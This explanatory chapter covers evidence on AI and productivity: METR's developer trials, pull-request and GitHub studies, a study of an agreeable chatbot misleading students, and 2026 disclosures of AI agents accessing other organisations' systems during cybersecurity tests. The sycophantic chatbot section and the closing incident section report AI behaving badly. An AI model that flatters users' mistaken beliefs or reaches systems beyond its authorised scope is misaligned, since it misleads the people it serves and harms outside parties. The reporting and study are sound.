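The trial was small, and the developers knew when they were using AI and reported their own times. Some said that taking part had led them to use it more than was productive. The developers were also experts on the code they worked on, which leaves AI less room to help. Becker and colleagues say the result does not rule out that AI speeds up other developers, or that later tools would speed up these ones.

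### Developers who would not work without AI

In August 2025 METR began a larger trial with newer tools. METR (2026) reports results from 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. The returning developers took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new recruits took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Neither result rules out that AI made no difference. But METR thinks, partly from talking to participants, that AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than it had a year earlier. The 19% slowdown is therefore a finding about early-2025 tools, not an estimate for current ones.

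METR believes even the new figures are probably too low, because the people and tasks that benefit most from AI were missing. More developers declined to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made refusals more common. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks they did not want to do without AI.

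Keeping tasks out of a trial can hide a large benefit. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take an hour without AI. AI halves the time for four of them and makes no difference to the other six, so it cuts the total from ten hours to eight, a saving of 20%. If she leaves those four tasks out of the trial because she doesn't want to do them without AI, the researchers will find no saving.

Some developers were less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. Others used several AI agents, programs that carry out a series of steps on their own. These developers worked on something else while an agent was busy, so they found it hard to say how long a single task had taken.

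The developers' beliefs thus limited the evidence that METR could collect. A developer who is sure that AI saves hours on certain tasks will not do them without it, so neither she nor METR finds out whether she is right. She may well be right, but the developers in the first trial were also confident, and METR warns that self-reported time savings can be quite unreliable.

METR is therefore changing the design. It is considering shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay, and giving everyone the same fixed tasks again. It could also assign each developer to use AI for all tasks or for none. That would stop developers from holding back particular tasks, but would make it even harder to recruit those who refuse to give up AI. Records of ordinary work avoid the recruitment problem because nobody has to give up AI, but they lack the random assignment that made the first trial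 persuasive.

### What "productivity" counts

Studies based on records of ordinary work often report much larger productivity gains, partly because they measure something other than the time a task takes. Like "accuracy" in the hospital's imaging pilots, "productivity" can refer to several measures that give different results.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company where, in June 2025, the chief technology officer set a target of doubling productivity within a year by using AI. The company measured productivity by merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which colleagues normally review before someone merges it into the main version.

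He and colleagues had records of 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer wrote 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. To estimate how much of this increase was due to AI, they compared each developer's output before and after starting to use it, allowing for changes among colleagues in the same months. Their main estimate is that AI use raised output by 46%. Two other methods, which compare new users only with people who had not yet started, gave less certain estimates of about 14% and 18%. The researchers argue that these methods understate a benefit that grows with use.

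Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and then kept rising with use, so a trial of a few weeks might have missed most of the gain. The increase was much larger in projects begun since 2022 than in older ones, where the smaller increase could have been due to chance. This fits METR's finding of a slowdown in large, mature projects, although the two studies used different measures and covered different tools.

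The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, so the developers did not reach the target simply by splitting their work into smaller pieces. But He and colleagues acknowledge that none of their checks measures how much the added code accomplishes.

A manager who followed only the target would also have missed a decline in human review. The share of pull requests that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the total number rose to 3.1 times its early-2025 level. As a result, the number with no human review rose about ninefold. By the end, AI tools reviewed most of the code, and human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment.

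The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, which He and colleagues take as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. However, developers can reverse a faulty change only after someone finds the fault, and they were now reading a smaller share of the code. The company could have checked for unnoticed faults by having experienced engineers closely review a random sample of the changes that no human had read.

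*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) examines how much of the extra code reaches the public. The researchers used data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code, and matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from a year earlier. The table shows the combined effect of adopting three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone. A commit is a saved set of related changes, and a release is a numbered version of the finished software.

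| What the researchers counted | Level after adopting all three generations |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains by the human work that remains at each stage, such as reviewing changes and preparing a release. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI's output and this human work is 0.25, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. Suppose that code and human work matter equally at one stage, and that both start at 1. With this elasticity, the stage's output is

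output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × human work⁻³)^(−1/3)

If human work stays the same, doubling the code raises output by only 21%, and unlimited code would raise it by at most 26%. A developer who correctly notices that code is being written twice as fast could therefore still be far too optimistic about how soon the product will be ready.

The researchers also found that the number of new apps generally rose in the Apple, Google Play and Chrome stores and on SourceForge, a site for downloading software. But the new apps' total use in the first three months after launch, measured by ratings or downloads, did not rise on any of the four. The extra apps may have been poor, or people may not have found them yet. The data leave out software that companies write for their own use, where much of the benefit could lie.

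Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, urges similar caution about Anthropic's report that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. The increase does not mean they did eight times as much research, because coding is only part of their job. If the new code is as good and concise as the old, he still estimates that coding agents alone more than doubled researchers' effective output, though he notes that some colleagues disagree.

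The research organisation Epoch AI tries to measure the work behind a code change more directly by asking three AI models how long an experienced engineer would need to reproduce it without AI. This avoids rewarding long-winded code, but the result depends on how well the models estimate human effort.

### A chatbot that agreed with its users

Experienced developers can often judge AI-generated code themselves. In METR's first trial, three-quarters of the developers said they read every line of it. Novices are less able to judge the code, and a chatbot that agrees with them can leave their mistakes uncorrected.

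In *Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues, 2025), 24 undergraduates who knew the basics of machine learning each tried to improve two faulty models, one that predicted people's income and one that predicted wine quality. The researchers had planted four errors in each model. Each student worked on one model with a chatbot instructed to support the student's beliefs, right or wrong, and on the other with a chatbot that ran on the same AI model but had no such instructions.

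The students rated 12 statements about the task from −100 (certainly false) to 100 (certainly true) before and after spending 10 to 15 minutes with each chatbot. The researchers reversed the scores for false statements so that a positive score always meant a correct belief, then averaged them.

The students' scores improved with the ordinary chatbot but not with the agreeable one. The agreeable chatbot lowered the final score by about 22 points among students who seldom used chatbots, but by only about 4 among frequent users. The number of correct beliefs did not differ significantly, so the ordinary chatbot helped mainly by making students' confidence match the facts better, especially where they had started with a wrong belief.

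The students' work differed much more. With the ordinary chatbot, they achieved on average 49% of the possible improvement in the model's F1 score, which combines precision and sensitivity. With the agreeable one, they achieved 5%, which was not clearly above zero. They followed unhelpful advice in 47% of their interactions with the agreeable chatbot and 3% of those with the ordinary one.

Bo and colleagues use "mental model" to mean the students' beliefs about the faulty code. Of the 24 students, 17 did not notice that one chatbot was more agreeable. Twelve of these saw no difference between the chatbots, and five mentioned other differences, such as formatting or tone. The students rated the two chatbots about equally helpful and reliable. They did notice some of the effects, since they thought the agreeable chatbot had offered fewer alternative ideas and that their mental models of the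 code had improved less with it.

Some students blamed themselves for the difference. One thought the work had gone badly because their questions were uninformed. That was partly right, since the agreeable chatbot did worse mainly when a question contained a mistake. But this belief could lead a student to work on writing better questions instead of doubting the chatbot's answers.

The experiment probably exaggerates the difference between the chatbots that people normally use. The students had to write down their theories first, which gave the agreeable chatbot something to agree with. A separate AI model with access to the solutions also identified the students' mistakes for both chatbots, so the ordinary one may have corrected them better than a commercial chatbot would.

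### Test environments that staff believed were isolated

Staff can also be wrong about a system's test environment. In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that AI agents had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests.

OpenAI and Anthropic had both meant their tests to run in isolation. OpenAI's isolation failed during its test, according to BTPM's *Why did OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models hack other companies?* (2026), whereas Anthropic's tests had an open internet connection. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes the open connection to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, an outside testing firm, and states that neither company knew about the connection.

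| Incident at Anthropic | When it happened | When staff found it |
|---|---|---|
| Earliest of the first three | April 2026 | 23–24 July 2026 |
| A fourth | January 2026 | August 2026 |

Anthropic began looking only after OpenAI announced its incident on 21 July. The two affected organisations that Anthropic could reach had not noticed anything either, so staff had received no complaint that might have made them question their assumption. The evidence was in the test records, and Anthropic admits that both companies could have reviewed them more thoroughly.

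The first search covered 141,006 test runs in which Anthropic thought its models could have reached the internet. It missed a set of runs that also had access, so it may have relied on another wrong assumption about which tests had a connection. Anthropic says a later search of about 481 million records found the same four incidents.

The staff's beliefs are largely inferred from these accounts. The most direct evidence is that Anthropic told the models in written instructions that they had no internet access, though staff may have reused a standard sentence without thinking about it. "Misunderstanding" could mean that each company thought the other had closed the connection or that neither had considered it. Anthropic has an interest in describing the incidents as operational mistakes rather than faults in its models, and BTPM's account relies on Anthropic's statement.
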